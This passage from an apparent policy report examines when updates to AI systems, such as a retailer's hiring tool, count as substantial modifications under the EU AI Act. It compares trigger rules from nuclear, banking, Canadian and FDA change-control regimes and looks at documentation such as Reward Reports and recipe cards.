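**All job roles.** The retailer still uses the tool only for outside candidates, with the same data and functions, but extends it to every job it advertises. CERRE finds it harder to judge a purpose that expands within one listed use than one that moves to another listed use. Here, the written purpose suggests that a new assessment is needed. The vendor assessed the tool for entry-level retail jobs, which differ from a job such as accountant, and the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context of use. The main argument against a new assessment is that nobody has changed the system itself. If the vendor had assessed the tool for recruitment in general, there would be little reason for a new assessment.

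**Routine retraining.** HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for the retraining, with a schedule and limits on how far results may move, the exception applies, and this is the clearest of the four cases. Without such a plan, the need for a new approval depends on the size of the shift. CERRE gives retraining on new datasets that affects accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that can affect compliance. A retailer that does not measure accuracy by subgroup will not know whether this has happened.

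**New scoring weights.** HR changes how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's settings screen. No code or training data changes, yet the tool may now select different people. Suppose one applicant scores 90 for experience and 50 for weekend availability, and another scores 60 and 90. If experience counts for 70% of the total, the first applicant ranks higher, by 78 to 69. If HR reverses the weights, the second ranks higher, by 81 to 62, and parents who cannot work on Saturdays become less likely to be shortlisted.

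The vendor can argue that it foresaw such adjustments because it built the screen for them, but building the screen does not mean it tested every value a customer might choose. The exception could fairly be read to cover only the range of weights the vendor assessed, though this is not explicit in the Act. HR departments are also least likely to recognise this variant as a modification, although it changes the system's objective in the terms used here.

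A vendor may replace the general-purpose model inside a tool with a newer version that significantly affects the accuracy of the tool's predictions. According to CERRE, whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update. If it did not, the change looks like a substantial modification, because it affects accuracy, which is a legal requirement. Even if the new model is better on average, it may be worse for some groups. Experiments by Li and colleagues also showed that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can still behave differently. An assessment that mentioned future model upgrades would therefore be a weak basis for the exception unless it also set the tests that each new model had to pass.

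Companies often test an update by giving a random share of users the new version and comparing the results, which is known as A/B testing. CERRE notes that the law could treat this either as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate regulated route for that, with a testing plan and informed consent. For a hiring tool, the difference matters to applicants because those who get the new version during the trial are competing for real jobs.

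### What guidance could settle

CERRE proposes three elements for the Commission's guidelines. The first is a set of general criteria covering new functions that create or heighten risks, and changes in behaviour that significantly affect the system's performance or qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible, provided they do not favour one technology over another.

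The second element is a list of the places where a change can occur. The model can change through fine-tuning or new kinds of data, and the system around it can change through new tools, data sources or instructions. Safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds, can also change. So can the organisation, for example when the provider hands control to the deployer or someone alters the arrangements for human oversight. A retailer that removed the recruiter who used to check the tool's rejections would be making an organisational change, even though the software stayed the same. The chemical industry's management of change includes personnel for a similar reason.

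The third element is lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU guidance on medical software already includes examples of both and a flowchart, and draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, covers the same question for software updates. The European Commission has since published guidance on that law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The definitions in the two laws have the same structure, but the security guidance is useful mainly as a method, because an update can make a hiring tool less fair without giving attackers a new way in.

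Such lists would help more with the model swap and the retraining than with the scoring weights, because whether new weights are acceptable depends on which applicants they favour and whether anyone tested them.

### Trigger rules in other fields

Other regulators have faced the same problem with systems that change often, and they chose different criteria. In each case below, the organisation that makes the change is the first to classify it.

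| Rule | Yardstick | Result if the change crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(23) | The initial conformity assessment | New conformity assessment |
| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59 | The plant's updated safety report | Licence amendment before the change |
| EU bank model rule, Regulation 529/2014 | Lists of changes and the effect on measured risk | Permission, or notice before or after |
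| Canada's federal directive | The published impact assessment | Updated assessment |

The American nuclear rule has the most detailed criteria. An operator may change its plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. They refer to the accidents and equipment malfunctions that the plant's safety report has already evaluated. The operator needs a licence amendment if a change would:

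1. make one of those accidents more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. increase the consequences of such an accident more than minimally;
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
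7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material; or
8. depart from an evaluation method that the report describes and the safety case uses.

The first four criteria concern known dangers that get worse, and the next two concern dangers that nobody has evaluated. A reviewer of the hiring tool could ask whether the change would make wrongful rejections more common, and whether it could produce an error the vendor never considered, such as marking down an employee for time spent on jury service. The last criterion has no obvious counterpart in the AI Act's definition, which covers changes to the system but not to the method of judging it. A vendor that switched to a more forgiving measure of bias would get better-looking results without changing its tool.

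None of the eight criteria mentions a change of purpose. A nuclear power station has one purpose, so its regulator can concentrate on how dangerous it is. The criteria also depend on a long list of accidents that engineers have already analysed, which few providers of AI systems could match.

Banks in the EU may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and lower estimates let them hold less capital. Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to these models by importance. As adopted in 2014, it requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission for any change on a list of material ones, which includes changing the definition of a loan default. The bank also needs permission if a change cuts risk-weighted exposures (the loans, weighted by their estimated risk) by at least 15% within the area the model covers, or by at least 1.5% across the whole banking group. Some lesser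 changes, including those that cut risk-weighted exposures in the model's area by at least 5%, require two months' notice. The bank can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

A scheme with several tiers avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Under the AI Act, a change either leads to a new conformity assessment or does not. The bank rule lets a bank notify the supervisor of a doubtful change, which is less work than an application and still gives the supervisor a chance to object. The rule's percentage thresholds cover only reductions in risk-weighted exposures, because those are the changes a bank has a motive to make. A hiring tool has no single comparable figure. A regulator could limit how far any group's shortlisting rate may move, but it would have to choose the groups and would miss other harms. The bank rule's list of material changes may be the better model, since it includes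 redefining default, which resembles changing an AI system's objective.

Canada's rule for federal agencies has the simplest trigger. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, an agency must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. The responsible official must review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes, regardless of how significant the change is. Using a benefits tool for a new group of claimants would require an update, even if the software stayed the same.

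The consequence is also milder, because updating an assessment is less demanding than seeking a new approval. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision, and the system needs approval from the head of the department or, at the top level, from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A change of scope that raises the level should therefore bring stricter duties. But the directive requires approval before a system enters production, and does not specify whether a system already in production needs a new approval.

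The AI Act places a similar duty on some deployers of high-risk systems. They must assess how their use of the system affects fundamental rights and update the information when they consider that it has changed, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026. The duty starts on 2 December 2027. It would not normally apply to a private retailer, but it would apply to a town council that used the same hiring tool. If the council extended the tool to all its vacancies, it would have to record the wider group of people affected, even if the extension was not a substantial modification.

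### Where to put the threshold

CERRE warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations. Developers constantly update AI systems, often to correct faults. If each correction required a new conformity assessment, a vendor might save corrections for one large release a year, leaving applicants subject to a known bias in the meantime. A vendor could also avoid a new assessment by leaving its system unchanged while the job market changes around it. CERRE therefore wants routine changes to generally remain outside the test.

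CERRE's argument that a low threshold prevents improvements is plausible, and the history of the nuclear rule supports it. However, CERRE gives no figures for improvements prevented this way, and the companies that supported the series would benefit from a high threshold. Until 1999, a nuclear operator needed prior approval for any change that might even slightly increase the probability or consequences of an evaluated accident. The NRC then adopted the present wording, "more than a minimal increase", so that operators could make changes with negligible effects without approval.

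A high threshold can miss small changes that add up. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 29% of women at its conformity assessment, and each monthly retraining lowers the rate for women by half a percentage point. Each drop is small enough to pass as noise, but after a year the rate for women is 23%. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one might never see a reason for a new assessment.

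Numerical thresholds do not prevent this. For example, a bank model might cover €10 billion in risk-weighted exposures, a small part of a large group's total. If four successive changes each cut the current figure by 4%, each is below the 5% that requires advance notice, but together they reduce it to about €8.5 billion. A single cut of that size, just over 15%, would have needed permission. The regulation forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones, but this rule does not cover four unrelated changes made in good faith over three years.

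Whether a change needs a new approval can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. The nuclear criteria refer to the safety report "as updated", so each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment and to the purpose that the provider assessed. A regulator could therefore compare the hiring tool's 23% with the original 29% and conclude that compliance is affected. However, the definition covers "a change", in the singular, and no single retraining caused the whole drop. The guidelines could settle in one sentence whether several retrainings can count as one change.

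Testing one system at a time can also miss changes whose effects spread to other systems. CERRE describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation, with looser settings for low-risk patients. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is part of a plan approved in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the same score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it has not been changed. None of the vendors has crossed a threshold, and only the hospital can see the combined effect.

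CERRE suggests periodically reassessing a system to check whether a series of updates, none substantial by itself, adds up to a substantial modification. Everyday development could continue between these checks. CERRE adds that the benefit should be weighed against the extra compliance burden, but does not estimate that burden or propose how often to reassess.

The work involved would probably vary a great deal with the kind of check. Running the original tests on the current version takes little work if the provider kept them and can automate them, and it would have exposed the fall from 29% to 23%. But those tests reflect the applicants of several years ago, so checking whether the tool still suits present applicants requires new data on who applied, whom the tool rejected and how the people hired turned out. Collecting that data is slow and, for rejected applicants, often impossible. It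 might be sensible to repeat the original tests every few months and collect new data every year or two, or sooner if the test results moved beyond a set limit.

A periodic check also makes the exact threshold less important. If someone compares the current system with the approved one every year, a regulator can allow more individual updates without a new approval, because a wrong decision about one of them will not last long. The regulator would still need a firm rule for changes that could do lasting harm before the next check, such as the retailer's move from recruitment to promotions, since a year of unfair promotions would be hard to reverse.

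## Changes approved in advance

A trigger rule applies only once somebody proposes a change. A regulator can also act earlier, by reviewing future changes together with the product and setting the tests that each must pass. The AI Act's exception for planned changes relies on this idea, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed version, which it calls a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

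The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 162 days from submission to clearance for AI devices authorised in 2024.

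The FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice, and the agency reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts. The advice is not binding, and a plan is optional. A manufacturer that wants one submits it with the application for the device. If reviewers accept the device but not the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

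### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It includes only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and it states whether people or software will carry them out and whether every user will get the same version. In an FDA webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff advised manufacturers to keep the list short. They said three types of change generally suit a plan: improvements in measured performance after retraining, new sources of input (such as another make of scanner), and limited changes in use, such as authorisation for a subgroup of the original patients once there are enough data on them.

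The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates, and it sets the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer builds the new version. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the device as it was before any changes. Using this fixed baseline should reveal a gradual decline like the hiring tool's. A competitor may seek clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan. The law requires the competitor to compare its product with the version of that device that existed before any changes under the plan.

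### The decision path

When a change is ready, the manufacturer works through the following steps:

1. Check whether the description of modifications includes the change.
2. If it does, check whether the work followed the protocol and the result met the acceptance criteria.
3. If both answers are yes, release the new version and document the change and the analysis. No new submission is necessary.
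4. If either answer is no, assess the change under the ordinary rules, as if there were no plan.

The fourth step doesn't always lead to a new submission, since an unlisted change may be minor. But a listed change that departs from the protocol probably will need one, because the list contains only changes that would otherwise require a submission.

The FDA illustrates advance approval with a hypothetical imaging system packaged with an imaging drug. The software analyses images in real time and highlights lesions that may be cancerous. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a preset level. The manufacturer retrains it as the protocol requires and makes image processing 20% faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original. The manufacturer can release this version without a new submission.

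The manufacturer then wants to distribute a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan does not include this change, which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission. The software may need few changes, but a different dose could change how lesions appear in the images. If it did, the earlier accuracy figures would no longer apply.

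If a retrained model's performance is disappointing, the manufacturer can keep the old model without breaching the plan. Releasing the retrained model anyway would depart from the authorised plan, which generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law. The FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### Why a plan stops at the intended use

Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use, the American counterpart of the intended purpose in EU law. The FDA also generally expects changes to stay within the indications for use, which state the conditions and patients the device is for, but it allows narrow exceptions, such as adding a compatible device. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, likewise read both the American and European rules as excluding a new intended use and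 changes that introduce new risks.

A plan can therefore cover a changing specification, but it cannot authorise a move to a new use. This limit is justified because reviewers cannot set an acceptance test without a baseline, suitable test cases and a view of which errors are tolerable. They have all three for the patients in the imaging system's original studies. If the manufacturer also wanted advance permission to screen healthy people, nobody would yet know how often lesions occur in that group, how the software performs on them, or how many unnecessary biopsies would be acceptable.

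Keeping the old limits would not solve this. The screening test discussed earlier was as sensitive and specific in the general population as in the clinic, but most of its positive results there were wrong. A plan that set minimums only for those two measures would have allowed the move to the general population.

A change control plan that covers a new use removes the regulator's review of the results before that use begins. The manufacturer could set endpoints in advance and promise to go ahead only if the results were good enough, much as researchers routinely fix the endpoints of a clinical trial before they know how a treatment will work in a new group of patients. But a regulator normally examines the results of a trial, including side effects that nobody had thought to list as endpoints, before it permits the new use. Removing this review is reasonable when the setting is familiar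 and the open question is whether a new version still performs well. In an unstudied setting, however, a reviewer most needs to see the unexpected results.

The difficulty can arise even when the use stays the same. A webinar participant asked whether the maker of a device with conventional software could use a plan to introduce AI methods later. An FDA scientist replied that this would be "a little bit problematic", because the studies supporting the original software may differ greatly from those an AI version needs. A plan works best when the manufacturer has already run the kind of test that the change will have to pass.

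### A plan in practice

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 related conditions. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. The first version analysed only chest CT scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, used the plan to add a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version. The update changed the inputs and the model but not the purpose or the intended patients.

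*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the original and new versions of a diagnostic device on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version had to meet the endpoints set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to the original, meaning the data had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in either measure.

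| Measure, all 300 patients | First version | Second version | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10, so the update passed. They also include zero, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The updated version made three more correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217. On the 137 thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is intended for, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5% and specificity from 82.5% to 84.5%. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

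The margin was fairly wide, since a 10-point fall in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 cases. However, the company had set it in the protocol before seeing the results, based on the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, and tissue samples supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases. But the study behind the original authorisation used the same 300 patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include IMVARIA staff, acknowledge that the comparison is no substitute for a new external study. If the company tested many future updates on this group, it might end up choosing versions that happened to suit these patients. The case shows that a company can carry out a planned change as intended, but it is weaker evidence that patients benefited from this one.

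### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have followed this route. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that for 72% of the plans, public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users. For the rest, a hospital could not learn from those documents everything it might need to know about how the product would change.

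Almarie and colleagues found a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 of the other 626 devices, which the FDA authorised in 2023 and 2025, would have had plans. It seems more likely that the two teams counted differently than that the number of plans fell sharply in 2025. By either count, at least five in six newly authorised devices had no plan.

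Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Updates were also rare before the guidance. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Some manufacturers may see no need for significant changes, or may prefer to apply when a change is ready. To prepare a plan, they must also design tests for versions they may never build.

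### Changes nobody foresaw

A more basic explanation may be that manufacturers often cannot say what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan covers only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. It adds that manufacturers in the US and elsewhere have found that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. One of the five authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the argument doesn't depend on the industry's interests.

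The scope can be narrow, as in Fibresolve's plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues could not determine how much age, sex and lung capacity each contributed to the result. They explain that this would have required configurations of the model beyond the two versions specified under the plan.

A broader plan would leave more room for new ideas, but reviewers would know less about what they were approving. A promise to adopt "improved models" covers almost anything, and no test written today could catch every way such a model might fail. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". The FDA's guidance covers devices that learn continuously, and the agency's staff suggest setting boundaries for automatic updates. For generative AI, the guidance's only specific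 recommendation is to talk to the agency early.

This matters for products built on another company's general-purpose model. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, imagine a tool that helps decide how urgently patients need care. When the supplier of the underlying model retrains it, the tool starts to rank patients differently, although the company responsible for the tool has changed nothing. That company could hardly have described the change in advance. Setting tests for every new version, as with the hiring tool, would help only if the supplier let the company keep using the old version until the new one passed.

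### The European proposal

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical device rules that would introduce change control plans. As in the United States, a manufacturer would submit the plan with its application and could then make the planned changes without a new authorisation. Freyer and colleagues say that manufacturers often avoid the burden of repeated assessments by selling devices with a model that never changes, so the reform could make updates more common. They welcome the plans but criticise the proposal for not addressing open-ended learning and AI agents. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform, and adoption is likely in 2027 or 2028.

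For now, a manufacturer has to satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. According to Khan and Saeed, "substantial modification" in the AI Act has no direct equivalent in the Regulation. A planned change might therefore be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one under the Regulation. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AEGIS* that no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent of the American plan.

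The AI Act also does not specify how detailed a plan must be, as Khan and Saeed point out. A manufacturer might write only that it will retrain its model regularly and maintain accuracy. Or it might commit to retraining every six months on scans from the same types of machine, and to releasing the result only if sensitivity is no more than two points below the original for men and for women. An assessor could check the second plan against test results, but the Act does not make clear whether the first would be enough. Until there are standards, Khan and Saeed propose reading the Act cautiously and treating any retraining that alters the clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation as a substantial modification. Applied strictly, this reading might require a new assessment even for a planned improvement, in which case the exception would cover very little.

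Even the American guidance leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer and the reviewers. Afdideh and colleagues note that neither the US nor the EU framework specifies which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version, or what performance is acceptable. They built software that applies rules of this kind automatically and tested it on a model for predicting sepsis. One retrained version had a sensitivity of 0.702, above the fixed minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the first version. The permitted drop was 0.015, so the software referred the retrained version for clinical review instead of approving it. The thresholds were illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to justify its own by analyzing the harm that missed cases cause.

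A single threshold also does not determine what to do when an update helps some patients and harms others. González and colleagues want manufacturers to decide this before approval, along with how much weight to give each measurement and how large a change in performance counts as substantial. Otherwise, manufacturers will make these choices after they have seen the results and have a new version ready to sell.

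## Records that follow the system through its changes

Tests fixed in advance are only useful if somebody writes them down where others can find them. The people who built the system may have left by the time someone reviews a new use years later, so the reviewer depends on written records for nearly everything else too. At Flixborough, the only drawing of the bypass pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor.

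From the file on a system, the reviewer needs to be able to learn:

- its original purpose, and whom it was meant to serve;
- the alternatives its designers rejected, and why, since an option that was wrong for the first domain may be right for the next;
- what the designers assumed about the domain, for example that viewers can skip a video;
- which tests they ran, on whom, and what those tests could not show;
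- every later change, with its date, author and reason.

The most common records cover only part of this. A model card, a short document published with a model, describes the model's recommended use, its performance on the main measures and any known ethical problems. A datasheet explains why and how somebody collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Both describe something already finished. Gilbert and colleagues add in their white paper that a model card usually covers a component that can go into many products, such as a face detector, so it mainly helps engineers who already know the setting. A school could learn from a model card how accurately the video app predicts watch-time, but probably not why the company chose watch-time or what else it considered.

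### The six parts of a Reward Report

A Reward Report covers one system in one deployment. The system's designers start the report before release and keep revising it afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues divide it into six parts, which the table applies to the school's decision about the video app.

| Part | What it records | What the school would look for |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, the dates it is in force, a contact | Who can answer questions about the objective |
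| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures that people monitor, known failures | Why the company chose watch-time, and whether it monitors anything else |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who is affected, how they can contest its decisions | Whether anyone considered teachers and pupils |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, what data they use, what they left out | Whether the app treats a finished video as a sign that the viewer liked it |
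| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far their results can be trusted | Whether any test included children |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an early update, the changelog | What has changed since those tests |

The last part of a Reward Report sets a regular interval for revisiting the report and lists update triggers, which are events that call for an earlier revision. A trigger might be a safety measure that crosses a set limit, or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to require it. Each entry in the changelog gives the date of an update and the reason for it in light of earlier reports. Designers should also write down what they expect a planned change to do, so they can later check whether they were right. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference between a Reward Report and other documentation for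 machine learning.

### A worked example

Their most detailed example is a hypothetical traffic controller at a freeway exit in the Oakland and Berkeley area of California. The state's transport department, Caltrans, runs it. The controller recommends lanes and acceleration to self-driving cars, which steady the traffic around them and so prevent stop-and-go waves. At each moment its reward is

v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

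Here v is the overall speed of the traffic, v* is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. The controller loses reward when traffic departs from the desired speed or when one of these cars follows less than a second behind another vehicle. The constant v* at the start of the formula rewards the controller for avoiding collisions, because a collision ends the training simulation. The formula has no term for the type of vehicle or the streets beyond the exit.

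| Version | Date | Changelog entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 October 2020 | First report, based on simulation only |
| 0.2 | 1 January 2021 | Trial on the real road begins; Caltrans and the two cities agree to meet about every six weeks |
| 0.3 | 14 February 2021 | The controller does worse than in simulation, so engineers extend the stretch of road it plans over from 500 to 800 metres |
| 0.4 | 1 April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the controller slows diesel vehicles; officials start monitoring them but leave the reward alone |
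| 0.5 | 15 May 2021 | Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit |
| 0.6 | 12 June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles in their streets; officials set up a taskforce |

Officials found the cause of the complaints by going through the changelog. The controller had discouraged diesel vehicles from using the exit, so their drivers took residential streets instead. Its behaviour was still within the desired limits on the main performance measures, so the reward would not have revealed the problem. Many of the complaints came from Emeryville, a neighbouring city that had no part in the regular meetings.

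The update triggers for this system include collisions, near misses, a new type of vehicle, a new local law, and a significant change of staff in the cities' public works departments.

Such a document is hard to keep consistent, even in an invented case. The changelog records the diesel problem under version 0.4, but the report's list of known failures dates it to version 0.3. The Reward Report that Gilbert and colleagues wrote for MovieLens, a real film recommender that researchers at the University of Minnesota launched in 1997, has a more serious gap. Until version 4.0 came out in November 2014, MovieLens ranked films by predicted rating alone. Since then, recent popularity has counted for 10% of the ranking. The report mentions this change of objective in its section on metrics, but the changelog entry for version 4.0 omits it and covers only changes such as a new interface and a choice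 of prediction models.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep a technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV. The file must describe in detail any changes to the system and its performance that the provider has determined in advance, and explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. The people responsible must date and sign all test reports, including those on these changes.

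Point 6 of the AI Act annex requires the provider to describe the "relevant changes" it has made over the system's life. The annex also requires the main design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. It covers much of the same ground as a Reward Report, but it requires less about later changes than about the original design. Point 6 does not expressly require the provider to record who made each change or why, and it does not specify which changes are "relevant".

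The technical file also covers only the provider's own changes. If a retailer starts using a hiring tool for promotions without telling the provider, the file may be complete and still contain nothing about promotions. A deployer ordinarily receives instructions for use rather than the technical file, so the retailer's reviewer may not see the original test reports. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the provider has to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The file on an old system may therefore be gone by the time somebody proposes a new use for the system.

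A vendor may also lack the information it needs to fill in the file. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements, including Annex IV, into a list of questions for developers of recruitment tools. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that a vendor building on another company's general-purpose model must show that the finished tool complies, but may not be able to get the technical details from the model's supplier.

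### Recipe cards for models that are retrained

Most records describe a single version of a model, although many organisations retrain their models regularly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, October 2026) points out that training the same model again in the same way can produce a failure, because chance affects details such as the order in which the model sees its training data. The paper uses "recipe" for everything except chance that determines the result: the starting model, the data, the training procedure and the software. It proposes adding a recipe card to the model card to state how often the recipe fails.

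To write a card, the developer first sets a minimum score, the highest acceptable failure rate and the number of training runs. It then completes all the runs and counts those that score below the minimum, including any it would normally discard. The card also records who chose these limits and who accepted the risk for a particular deployment.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, the chance of 22 successes in a row is 0.9²², or just under 10%. It therefore takes at least 22 runs without a failure to claim with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most 10% of the time. Claiming with 99% confidence that it fails at most 1% of the time takes at least 459 runs without a failure.

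Choi and colleagues tested 36 recipes for detecting false answers from AI systems, running each 59 times, and set the minimum score at 0.70. One recipe had a mean score of 0.884, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below the minimum, and several scored close to what guessing would achieve. A reviewer who judged recipes by their mean score would have approved 27 of the 36, including 15 that failed in more than one run in ten.

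The results also show that a training recipe that works in one domain can fail in another. A recipe based on the language model BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on question-and-answer data, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. A recipe card written for the question-and-answer data would have been correct but misleading as a guide to dialogue, which is why Choi and colleagues want anyone who trains on new data to write a new card.

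For a provider that plans regular retraining, a recipe card could supply evidence for the planned changes in its Annex IV file, although neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules on change control plans explicitly require a failure rate. Making the card takes little time for small models. On the researchers' hardware, 59 runs took under 7 minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for the much larger Qwen3-14B. It would take far longer for a model that needs days to train. Choi and colleagues concede that no outsider can confirm that the developer, who has an interest in a good result, counted every run. They have not yet studied whether recipe cards change anyone's decisions.

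### A sample change record

A record of a single change can be much shorter than a full Reward Report. The following invented example covers the move of the retailer's hiring tool to internal promotions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | No. 7, proposed on 11 January 2027 by the HR operations manager |
| Old purpose | Rank outside applicants for entry-level retail jobs |
| New purpose | Rank current employees for promotion to shift supervisor |
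| Reason | Stores choose supervisors by different criteria, and staff have complained |
| Alternative rejected | The same structured interview in every store, because it would take managers more time |
| Technical change | Same model, with performance reviews and attendance records as new inputs |
| Assumptions that no longer hold | The scoring profile describes the job. All candidates provide the same kind of information (managers write reviews differently). The tool has no data on sick leave or parental leave. A rejected candidate can easily apply elsewhere. |
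| Tests that still count | Security tests, except for the connection to staff records |
| Tests to repeat | Accuracy, using past promotions and how they turned out. Selection rates by sex, age and disability, and for people who have taken leave. All results with and without attendance data. |
| Approver | Operations director; no use in real promotions before the test results are in |
| Review date | 1 October 2027, or earlier if any group's selection rate falls more than five percentage points below the average |

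The row on assumptions is the most important because it determines which tests the retailer has to repeat. It is also the hardest to complete, since the HR department can list only the assumptions it knows about. If the vendor never disclosed that it had tuned the tool on applications from people under 30, for example, nobody at the retailer would think to write that down. Recording the rejected alternative also helps if the tests go badly, because the next reviewer will know that structured interviews were an option and that the objection to them was the demand on managers' time.

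The record leaves out HR's plan to analyse video recordings. Video analysis needs different tests, and a single approval for both changes could allow the riskier one based on evidence for the other.

### Are the records complete, current and used?

Most of the evidence comes from public model cards, since researchers rarely see companies' internal files. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and adapt these models. Of the 500, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 had a policy on acceptable uses. Within this group, the more popular models were no better documented.

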